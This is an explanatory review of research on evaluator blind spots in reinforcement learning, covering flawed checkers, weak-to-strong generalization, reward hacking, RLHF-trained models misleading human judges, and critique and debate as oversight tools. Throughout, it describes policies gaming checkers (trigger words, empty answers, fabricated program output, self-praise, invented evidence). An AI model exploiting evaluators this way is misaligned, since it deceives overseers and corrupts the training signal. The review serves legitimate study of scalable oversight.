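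Even with every label wrong, the loss was only 9.8 points, which fits Lv and colleagues' view that training on such problems partly brings out abilities the model already has. The result supports critics who expect a capable model to withstand many wrong labels, but not the claim that these errors cancel out.

Gupta and Joshi cite another result that is hard to reconcile with the formula for random errors. Training with judges that were right 81% of the time or less made a policy worse, while training with judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. A judge that is 81% accurate on both right and wrong answers has a *J* of 0.62, which should be more than enough for training to improve the policy.

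### Students that outperform their teachers

Another reply accepts that evaluators make systematic errors but holds that a capable model can overcome them. The main evidence is *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and outperforms it. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes an experiment in which Burns and co-workers at OpenAI trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on correct labels for a task, then used it to label new examples and trained the much larger GPT-4 on those labels. In some settings GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2, although it had seen only GPT-2's imperfect labels. GPT-2 stands in for human evaluators, and GPT-4 for a future model more capable than they are.

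Moniri and Hassani analyze three ways this can happen, using simple mathematical models in place of language models:

- The teacher has fitted its own training data too closely, so its labels contain random detail. A student with a stronger penalty on complicated solutions smooths the detail away. This can't help if the teacher's own penalty was already strong enough.
- The student's design or earlier training suits the task better, so its penalty suppresses the wrong patterns and keeps the right ones. This can work even if the teacher was tuned as well as possible.
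- The task has an easy part, specific to that task, and a hard part common to many tasks. The student learns the easy part from the teacher and already knows the hard part from its earlier training.

The student does better in these cases because it doesn't fit some of the teacher's errors, or because it already knows something the teacher doesn't. It doesn't detect that a particular label is wrong in any of them.

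Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make precise which errors a student inherits. They divide the teacher's error *e* into a part that the student can represent, *Pe*, and a part that it can't, *Qe*. For a student that fits the labels as closely as its form allows, the squared errors are

$$\text{teacher: } \|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2, \qquad \text{student: } A + \|Pe\|^2,$$

where *A* is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student inherits every error it can represent and filters out the rest, so it beats the teacher when the filtered part, ‖*Qe*‖², is larger than *A*. The size of the teacher's error therefore doesn't settle how much the student inherits. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the teachers' average squared error is 5. In one, the student's error is 3. In the other it is 6, so the student is worse than its teachers.

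This supports the critics on scattered mistakes but counts against them on many blind spots. A student would have to memorize a thousand unrelated slips one by one to reproduce them, but it can easily represent a rule such as "neat proofs are valid," and a more capable student can represent more such rules. The student's prior knowledge can count against a false rule, which Li and Cai's filter leaves out because their student only fits labels. But prior knowledge helps only where the student already knows better than the evaluator.

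Li and Cai prove that disagreements between teachers can't reveal an error that all of them share, however much unlabeled data the developer collects. They construct two situations that produce identical unlabeled data but call for opposite decisions about which teacher to trust more. The developer needs some correct labels to tell the situations apart. They assume a simple kind of student, but the problem is more general, because adding the same error to every teacher's labels leaves their disagreements unchanged.

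Goel and colleagues tested how much it matters that student and teacher know different things by training student models on weaker models' labels, using 15 tasks and 12 pairs of models. Students gained more when they differed more from their teachers. If capable models' mistakes are becoming more alike, one source of these gains may shrink, at least when the teachers are also AI models.

### Are human errors predictable?

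Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that human raters' errors don't average out, because they are regular and predictable. He concludes that the best prediction of how people will rate an answer includes their mistakes, so a system that learned the ratings perfectly would expect high scores for answers that lead people into error. He adds that a system that perfectly maximized such ratings would kill the people giving them. Christiano and colleagues' human simulator is an example of a system that learns people's judgments, including their errors.

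Critics reply that neural networks can learn from extremely unreliable labels. In one experiment with images of handwritten digits, a network still performed well with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. These critics therefore expect biased ratings to reduce a future system's performance somewhat, but not to be fatal.

A network can learn to recognize digits from mostly wrong labels, provided that the right answer is the most common one. If an image has one correct label and twenty random labels spread evenly over the ten digits, the right digit gets three labels and every other digit gets two. The network only has to learn which digit is most common. Concentrating the wrong labels on one confusing digit until it was as common as the right one reduced accuracy from nearly 90% to about 50%. Yudkowsky's claim concerns questions on which the most common human answer is wrong, so a network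 that learns the most common answer learns the mistake.

Critics also cite weak-to-strong generalization, which bears more directly on the claim because a weak model's errors are not random. Readers of the published charts have drawn opposite conclusions. By one rough estimate, the weak teacher was right about 60% of the time on some language tasks, and the strong student agreed with about 90% of its right answers and about 70% of its wrong ones. The student was therefore wrong on about 34% of all questions, repeating the teacher's error on about 28% and making its own on about 6%.

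That looks like a student held back mainly by its teacher's mistakes. But the two models might have made some of the same mistakes even if both had learned from correct labels, because some questions are hard for both. The charts also show that larger students copied fewer of their teacher's errors, whereas we would expect them to copy more if greater ability mainly made models better at predicting mistakes. But in tests where the teacher's errors were easy to predict, the same research found that the strong student copied them heavily.

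Neither result tests Yudkowsky's conclusion about a system that maximizes human ratings perfectly, since no real system does, but both are relevant to his premise. A capable model can ignore errors that are hard to predict or that conflict with what it already knows, so models do not learn every mistake made by the humans who train them. But when an evaluator consistently applies a simple false rule, the error is easy to predict, and a model with no independent knowledge of the subject has no way to learn from its training that the rule is false.

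## How optimization moves errors into the blind spot

According to premise 3, training removes the errors an evaluator catches and keeps the ones she misses. This follows from simple arithmetic alone.

Suppose a policy attempts a hard task and 10 of every 100 outputs are correct. The evaluator accepts all 10 correct outputs and 5 of the 90 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 5.6%, which seems low. Training rewards every accepted output equally and continues until the policy produces almost nothing that the evaluator rejects. Correct outputs and accepted wrong ones become more common by the same factor, so there are still two correct outputs for every accepted wrong one.

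| Outputs the evaluator accepts | Correct | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Blind spot's share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (before training) | 10% | 5% | 85% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| 100% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 100% |

Training raises accuracy from 10% to 67%, but the evaluator now misses 33 errors in every 100 outputs instead of 5. She catches none of the remaining errors because training has removed only the kinds she can catch. This doesn't require any intent to deceive, or even a policy that represents the evaluator.

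If she had flagged the five outputs she couldn't judge and a better evaluator had rejected them, the same training would have ended with only correct outputs.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, supplies the mathematics behind the constant ratio. He analyzed an idealized form of GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and a penalty for moving away from the original model. At each step, the best policy gives an output *o* the probability

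$$\pi_n(o) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}{Z} \times \begin{cases} e^{\,\omega^+/\beta} & \text{if } o \text{ passes} \\ e^{-\omega^-/\beta} & \text{if } o \text{ fails.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$(*o*) is the output's probability under the original model, β is the strength of the penalty, ω⁺ and ω⁻ are the sizes of the advantages for passing and failing, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every passing output's probability is multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same as in the original model. If a share *c* of the original model's outputs are correct and pass, and a share *b* are wrong and pass, accuracy approaches *c*/(*c* + *b*) as failing outputs disappear.

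The result therefore also depends on the policy's starting accuracy. Suppose the same evaluator, with the same 5.6% false-positive rate, judges 100 outputs from a policy that is right half the time. She accepts 50 correct outputs and about 2.8 wrong ones, and training ends at about 95% accuracy. If the policy is right only 1% of the time, she accepts 1 correct output and about 5.5 wrong ones, and training ends at about 15%. So blind spots are most dangerous on tasks the policy can rarely do, which may include some of the safety research that Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to take on.

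Random errors would not have this effect, since training eventually removes wrong outputs that pass only by luck.

In a real neural network, though, the ratio can change, because training on one output also changes the probability of similar ones. Correct outputs may come to dominate if they share a method that works on many problems, but accepted wrong outputs may dominate instead if they share a feature that is easy to produce.

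### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a perfect checker to test how they affect training. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they always knew the right answer. They trained two models, a small Qwen and a seven-billion-parameter OLMo, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. With an error-free checker, the models' accuracy rose from roughly 20% to about 90%.

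They then repeated the training with a different error each time. Some errors were random and others were systematic, such as accepting any answer within 10% of the truth or any response that contained a particular word. The word triggers imitate the errors of real judge models, like those that approved a single colon as an answer. The table gives the share of 500 new problems that each trained model solved in one attempt.

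| What the checker did | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Made no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected correct answers that used a common math format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
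| Accepted anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

As in earlier experiments, random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic false positives were worse, causing either a plateau, in which the model improves but stops well short of what it could have reached, or a collapse, in which it loses the ability it started with.

The plateau occurred because the model had little left to learn from. With the checker that accepted answers within a set distance of the truth, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, a tenth of the way through training. Almost all of the model's errors were then in the blind spot, so nearly every answer in a group passed and the advantages were close to zero.

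"Certainly" and "python" earned the same reward, but the models learned the whole style of response in which each word usually appears, rather than just inserting the word into an otherwise unchanged answer. With "Certainly", a model opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. One such response gave −33.054 for the sum above, whose correct answer is 79.637.

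### Which triggers take over

Egashira and colleagues call the quantity that separates these cases the *conditional advantage* of a trigger *t*:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i).$$

$S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that output $y_i$ would receive from a perfect checker. Suppose a policy writes four answers to a problem, two of them correct. A perfect checker gives each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If the trigger appears in three answers, one correct and two wrong, its conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33. A negative value means outputs with the trigger tend to be worse than the others.

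One test of this idea used about 60 short phrases that already appeared in 5–15% of OLMo's answers. Each phrase had its own training run, with a checker that accepted any answer containing it. Four of these runs illustrate the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
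| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Rewarding phrases that tend to appear in good answers led to plateaus, even if the phrases were rare at first, because they spread along with the correct answers. Rewarding phrases that tend to appear in bad answers led to collapse if the phrases were common. For example, rewarding "reason step by" taught the model to repeat its instructions over and over instead of solving the problem. When a phrase associated with bad answers was rare, it usually died out, and the model ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker.

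A blind spot can therefore do no harm, even when the evaluator accepts every error in it, if the policy rarely or never makes those errors. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect. A checker that accepted anything within a certain range of lengths mostly delayed learning, since hitting a target length is difficult. The exception was a range near 300 tokens, about as long as the model's answers already tended to be.

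How consistently the evaluator makes an error also matters. When the checker accepted only 80% of wrong answers containing "python", training was much slower but did not collapse completely. When it accepted 50%, the model stopped exploiting the error. An evaluator who falls for a trick half the time may therefore be much safer than one who always falls for it, at least when the trick makes answers worse.

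These patterns held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But Egashira and colleagues planted simple errors in a simple task, and real evaluators may have many overlapping errors.

### Rejecting correct answers

False negatives are usually less dangerous. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer that was in English. At first that was almost all of them, yet both models still learned the arithmetic after a delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector.

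False negatives tend to correct themselves because a policy that escapes one gets accurate feedback from then on. A false positive rewards the policy for the error, so training gives it no incentive to change.

False negatives still do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which repairing a rule-based checker's false negatives raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. The policy also learns nothing about a subject in which the checker rejects everything. And false negatives can make a blind spot worse. If the evaluator in the opening example also rejected half of the correct outputs, she would accept 5 correct and 5 wrong ones, and training would end at 50% accuracy instead of 67%. But when Egashira and colleagues added their format-based false negatives to each kind of false positive, the results barely changed, presumably because the models soon learned to avoid the rejected format.

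### Occasional correct checking

Developers may be able to use an excellent evaluator for only a small fraction of training. Egashira and colleagues simulated this by alternating the flawed checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays. For "python", this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect checker on every second step.

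In most cases, the models kept using the trigger even after their accuracy recovered. They learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both checkers. The flawed checker then accepted everything, so only the training steps graded by the perfect checker still taught the models to be right. A developer who stopped using the perfect checker because accuracy had recovered would be left with one that accepted every error.

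### Judges with planted biases

Some judge models score open-ended writing and medical advice against a list of criteria, or *rubric*. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in such judges. One judge model scored each response on its merits, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response contained a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a rigid format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the response itself. The team trained a small Qwen model with each bias on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, for eight runs in total.

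The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The timing depended on how the feature related to good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this relationship in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, with an *odds ratio* that is above 1 if responses with the feature did well more often than those without it. The ratio was 1.02 in the run where exploitation started earliest, and 0.57 and 0.53 in the two runs where it started latest, at steps 460 and 478. Six runs is a small sample, but the result fits the work on conditional advantage, since a feature that accompanies good answers spreads along with them.

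The rigid format spread more slowly than the other features once the model had found it. When asked directly to write in that format, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with 95–100% for the others. Two runs showed no exploitation, probably because the feature was rare in that kind of response, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model might have found it with longer training.

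Exploiting the bias also made the models worse at the task. On a set of health questions, the model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, up from 42.8 before training. The models trained with a bias scored between 36.1 and 44.4, and the one that learned to praise itself scored lowest.

### Accuracy that collapses late

This can happen without anyone planting a bias. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math without using any correct answers. After each solution, they asked an evaluator model whether the answer was correct and based the reward on the probability it gave to "Yes". In the main experiment, the model being trained was also the evaluator.

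At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly matching that of a model trained on the true answers. A developer who stopped there would have had good reason to trust the evaluator.

After much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward continued to rise. The solutions became formulaic. They were filled with empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer many times.

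The collapse probably came late because correcting wrong answers was at first the easiest way to earn more reward. Once almost all the answers were right, most of the remaining differences in reward came from how convincing a solution looked. Because the reward was a probability, it could almost always go a little higher, whereas a pass-or-fail reward stops rising once every answer passes.

When Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four different evaluator models, the reward rose more smoothly. Accuracy still collapsed, because the policy found patterns that most of the evaluators endorsed.

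Showing the evaluator the true answer in 10% of cases kept accuracy stable, and showing it in 1% led to only a slight decline. This is much less checking than the "python" error required, where checking had to be perfect, perhaps because the policy was already almost always right when the trouble began. But the method still requires some problems with known answers.

Researchers call this pattern of rising scores and falling quality *reward-model overoptimization*, and Egashira and colleagues cite 2023 work by Gao and co-workers that measured how it scales in RLHF. Overoptimization can occur without a blind spot if the policy drifts toward outputs unlike any that people labeled. The evaluator can then expose the problem by looking at some of the new outputs. If the errors fall in her blind spot, she will approve of them too, so even a reward model that predicts her judgments perfectly will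 reward them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to watch for either problem. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same outputs. A training judge that is always slightly too generous would keep the gap between their scores constant, so a growing gap means that the policy is moving toward outputs that only the training judge scores highly, though the gap doesn't reveal errors that both judges miss.

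### People who became easier to mislead

Human evaluators can also get worse at judging a model as it trains. The best-known evidence comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and a second model to write programs. They scored the answers with reward models trained on human judgments. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

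Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. After training, the share of outputs they approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed.

Wen and colleagues also compared people's judgments on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the same tasks and time limits, the share of these wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for answers about stories when the reward model was built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it was a general one. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for their answers about stories, and to write programs that were harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

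Later work casts doubt on the story experiments. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training program cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. Jiaxin Wen, the original study's first author, explained that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either.

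Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the cut stories but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other experiments or repeat the study with human judges. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people.

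The story experiments are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. They better support the narrower claim that if the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognize it, training can reinforce only a convincing argument. When the right answer was available, training mostly reinforced that instead.

### Flawed tests that did little damage

The best evidence against premise 3 comes from a study of naturally occurring errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used a standard set of short programming problems, each with about three tests that wrong programs often pass. Another project has written about 105 additional tests per problem.

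Zhang trained a small Qwen coding model on 250 of these problems, rewarding it either for passing the original tests or for passing the additional ones. He ran each version five times for 400 steps, with everything else the same, and evaluated both with the additional tests on problems they had not trained on. Before seeing any results, he committed to treating a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points as acceptable.

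The models trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward but were only 0.20 points less accurate on new problems. The upper bound on the accuracy difference was 0.75 points, well inside the limit. Both versions did better on new problems than the original model. An audit of all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones found that about 48% were actually wrong, so the models had received a great deal of reward for bad code. In many of the other cases, the additional tests were at fault.

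The policy also did not learn to exploit the weak tests more over time. Among the programs that passed, 14.5% failed the additional tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The arithmetic in the opening example predicts this kind of stability, because there too the share of wrong outputs among accepted ones never changes. The share of outputs that were accepted did grow in that example, from 15% to 100%.

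Zhang found similar patterns in two other small models. Follow-up runs of 800 steps with both models also showed no growth, though the experiment could have missed a modest rise in one of them. The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs before training, so the weak tests had let existing mistakes through rather than introducing new ones.

One likely reason the damage stayed small is that the holes in the tests had little in common. The word "python" worked on every arithmetic problem, so each success made the policy more likely to use it on the others. But finding a program that passes three weak tests for one problem doesn't help the policy fool the tests for another. On the problem with the largest recurring hole, the 55 wrong programs Zhang confirmed were all different, so the policy hadn't converged on a single wrong solution even there.

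The average also combines very different error rates. On training problems that a check before training had marked as having weak tests, 45.9% of passing programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. On new problems with weak tests, models trained with the original tests did 1.6 points worse in the main experiment, but the difference was reversed in one of the other model families, so it may be due to chance.

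Zhang limits his conclusions to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short programs and up to 800 steps. Within those limits, his study is a counterexample to the claim that a policy will always find and amplify an evaluator's blind spots. The policy kept the errors that the tests missed, as premise 3 predicts, but it didn't get better at making them.

### Why a low initial error rate does not settle it

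Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The experiments suggest this is likely when the policy already produces the trigger occasionally, the trigger reliably fools the evaluator, and it works on many prompts. Honest success also has to be scarce, or so common that it offers little further reward.

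Chance also plays a role. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi with a pass-or-fail judge model, the policy collapsed in 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs. It mostly ended up giving empty answers, which the judge accepted, and the habit became fixed within about 170 steps. In another experiment, the judge tended to approve any output that opened as if reasoning would follow, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

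Earlier training can also trigger cheating. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, six models first learned from another model's solutions. Only 1.2% of these cheated the checker, so someone who inspected them would have found almost all of them honest. Two of the six models then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

An evaluator's error rate on the original model's outputs may be a poor predictor of how training will turn out. Egashira and colleagues showed this by halving the range of answers accepted by the checker that allowed approximate answers, so that it accepted answers that were slightly too high but not slightly too low, or vice versa. This checker made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, yet training with it led to worse results, especially for OLMo. The original range had allowed errors on both sides of the right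 answer, whereas the narrower one rewarded the model for consistently shifting its answers in one direction.

More accurate evaluators can also be easier to exploit. Egashira and colleagues cite a comparison by Huang and co-workers of rule-based checkers and language models as judges of math answers. The language models were more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the policies trained with them ended up worse than those trained with the rule-based checkers, because they had found ways to fool the language models.

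Measurements taken before training can still help locate the errors. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the original model and counted how many of those that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. These counts correlated strongly (0.80) with where training later rewarded such programs, and repairing the tests for 18 problems would have removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. But the check required the additional tests, and it predicted only how much wrong code training would reward, not how much damage this would do.

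Errors may also get harder to see as the policy improves. Zhang asked the judge model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to tell programs that had wrongly passed from correct ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.89 on the small model's programs but only 0.62 on programs it had written itself. The two sets of programs differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but an error rate that a developer measures on a weak model's mistakes could easily be too low for a stronger model.

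The most direct evidence that training moves errors into a blind spot comes from a study, described by Gupta and Joshi, in which judge models scored a policy's medical answers against rubrics. As training went on, the judges credited the policy with meeting new criteria. With a weak judge, the share of these newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet grew from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, that share did not grow, but other judges comparing the answers without a rubric still preferred the original model's answers to the trained policy's on 78.4% of the prompts. The strong judge had applied the rubric well, but the rubric left out some of what makes an answer good, so no judge that stuck to it could have flagged the difference.

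## Whether adversarial critique can expose errors the evaluator is confident about

The other main reply to the argument is that a second model can show the evaluator mistakes she doesn't suspect. A *critique* is this model's objection that a particular output contains a particular flaw. If critiques reliably exposed confident mistakes, unrecognized incompetence would be little worse than the recognized kind, because a developer could make it recognized by adding a critic.

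### Four steps from a blind spot to a flag

Take the annotator who approved a neat proof without noticing a gap in one step. Suppose the proof assumes that every continuous function on an open interval reaches a maximum. This is false, since *f*(*x*) = *x* has no largest value between 0 and 1 if the endpoints don't count. For a critique to save the label, four things have to happen:

1. The critic finds the flaw.
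2. The critic points to it, specifically enough for the evaluator to know where to look.
3. The evaluator can check the objection once she sees it.
4. The evaluator changes the label, or at least flags it.

In the best case, the critic names the step and gives *f*(*x*) = *x* as a counterexample, which the annotator confirms in seconds before marking the proof wrong. If the counterexample only makes her unsure, she can flag the proof, and the developer can send it to a mathematician.

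Each step can also fail. A critic that learned the same false rule about maxima as the evaluator will find nothing wrong with the proof. The lack of objections may make the evaluator more confident in it, as people who checked GPT-4's answers became more confident in them when their research turned up nothing.

The critic fails to direct the annotator to the error if it writes only that the proof "lacks rigor". It also fails if it lists twelve complaints, most of them about notation, and puts the missing maximum ninth, because the annotator finds the first three trivial and stops reading.

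Checking fails if she lacks the knowledge to assess the objection. Suppose the proof instead cites a theorem whose conditions don't hold in infinite-dimensional spaces. The critic correctly points this out, and the model that wrote the proof replies that the conditions do hold. She doesn't know the theorem, so she can't tell which of the two fluent, contradictory statements is right.

Finally, she may understand the objection and keep the label anyway, because she thinks the gap is easy to fill or because she no longer trusts the critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate between AI systems, saw this loss of trust in its experiments. Its critics could not reason privately before writing, so they often went through several supposed flaws before finding a real one. By then the judge model was suspicious of them.

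These losses multiply. In the 1,000-item example, 60 wrong labels are unflagged. Suppose the critic finds the flaw in 80% of these items and points clearly to 90% of the flaws it finds. The evaluator can check 70% of those objections, and she acts on 80% of the ones she confirms. Critique then corrects 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 40% of the unflagged wrong labels, or about 24.

### Critiques that are wrong

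A critique can also create an error. Suppose the annotator has approved a valid proof, and the critic objects that its third line divides by a quantity that might be zero. An assumption on the first page rules this out, but she has forgotten it. She can't see why the objection fails, so she marks the proof invalid.

If 400 of the evaluator's correct labels are approvals of sound work, and false critiques lead her to reverse 6% of them, the critic adds 24 wrong labels, as many as it corrected. The critic may still be worth using, because rejecting sound work usually does less damage in training than approving flawed work.

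People can be talked out of correct answers more often than that. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In some sessions, each person questioned a single AI adviser assigned to argue for or against the claim regardless of the facts. When the person started out wrong and the adviser argued for the truth, the person ended up right in 75% of 83 sessions. When the person started out right and the adviser argued for the falsehood, the person gave up the correct answer in 51% of 140 sessions. Being persuaded by the adviser was therefore only weak evidence that the adviser was right.

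In sessions where two AI debaters argued opposite positions for three rounds, people abandoned 12–20% of their correct answers, depending on how confident they had been, compared with 27–41% when they heard only one adviser.

False critiques are common partly because a model asked for a critique will nearly always write one. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) had five models review claims with known flaws. A human annotator checked a sample of 100 reviews and found that every one raised a concern, but 44 identified the actual flaw and 56 objected to something else. If a critic objects to everything, the evaluator learns nothing from the fact that it objected and has to judge the content of the objection.

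*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step could change a judge model's verdict even though the judge could inspect the evidence itself. Suppressing such changes also removed helpful corrections, so telling a judge to ignore what others have said does not fully solve the problem.

A critique that several evaluators share may also make them agree for the wrong reason. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small study in which four people rated a conference paper using the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to show that the critique caused the agreement, but if it did pull people toward one score, their ratings are not four independent opinions. A filter that drops items on which evaluators disagree would then keep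 more of the errors that the critique caused.

### What the early experiments tested

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* as a way to train models. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a person or a weaker model decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The proposal rests on the idea that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews the experiments that followed. Saunders and co-workers found in 2022 that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and co-workers found the same for code in 2024. In both studies, the critics sometimes made up problems. Saunders and co-workers also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticize.

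Other researchers tested debate with a judge who lacked information. In the design described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the judge answers questions about a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that only the debaters have read. The debaters can show the judge quotations that the system certifies as genuine. For comparison, the judge hears a single *consultant*, who argues for the right answer half the time. Rahman and colleagues report that people judging such debates reached 88% accuracy in a 2024 study by Khan and co-workers.

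These results have limited relevance to blind spots, because a judge who hasn't read the story knows that he hasn't, and the debate fills a gap he already recognizes. Debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the whole passage. A 2024 study by Kenton and co-workers also found that debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on mathematics, coding and logic problems.

The early studies mostly used models not trained to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first improvement in judges' accuracy from debate training, after an earlier attempt had found no significant gain.

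### Whether models find the flaw

Measuring the first two steps requires flawed work in which experts have already marked the errors. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled five such data sets, covering medicine, mathematics and science, programming, and other specialist subjects. Some errors were mistakes that language models made naturally, and others were planted by experts or models. The researchers asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 to decide whether each solution was flawed and, if so, to describe the error. Another model then compared this description with the expert's.

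The table gives the best model's score for naming the marked error in each type of flawed work.

| Flawed work | Share of errors the best model named |
|---|---|
| Solutions to questions that require a theorem | 87% |
| Answers to difficult medical questions | 80% |
| Solutions to graduate-level science questions | 69% |
| Arguments about a program that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason | 40% |

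On the medical questions, one clinician named only 34% of the errors, so a model can be a useful critic for an expert. Today's models would probably score higher on all four tasks. The 40% score is low partly because the task is ambiguous, and a human expert scored only 26% on it.

Detecting that a solution is flawed and identifying the error are different skills. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the error. If an evaluator is confident in a solution, a critic that can only report that it is probably flawed gives her no specific error to check.

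Recchia and colleagues also showed OpenAI's o3 model a correct solution alongside each flawed one. On the science questions, o3 then agreed with the experts about the first error 79% of the time, so models without the correct solution had missed some errors that a model could identify with it. A critic of truly new work would have no correct solution to compare it against.

### Whether the judge checks the objection

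Elasky and colleagues tested the next steps on tasks where the judge could see everything. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the stronger model also argued for its own solution. In the debate version, another copy of the stronger model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure how well each judge did.

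Debate raised the judge's score, which averages its performance on correct and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points on three of the five pairs of models. On those pairs, the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, which is the kind of improvement that matters most for training. The judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before.

Debate made no difference on the other two pairs, which Elasky and colleagues attribute to two unmet conditions. First, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and in these pairs it was no better. Second, the judge has to treat the critic's statement as a claim to verify. In the pairs where debate helped, judges worked through the solution themselves in at least 91% of their correct post-debate verdicts. In the other pairs, this rate fell once a critic joined. One judge verified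 67–82% of the time without a critic and 16–31% with one. With a critic, it summarized what the two sides had said instead of checking who was right.

Almost all of the benefit came from the judge's first look at the critique, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. A later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Five pairs of models are too few to establish this rule. A developer could test a critic and judge in advance, as Elasky and colleagues recommend, but the test needs problems with known answers.

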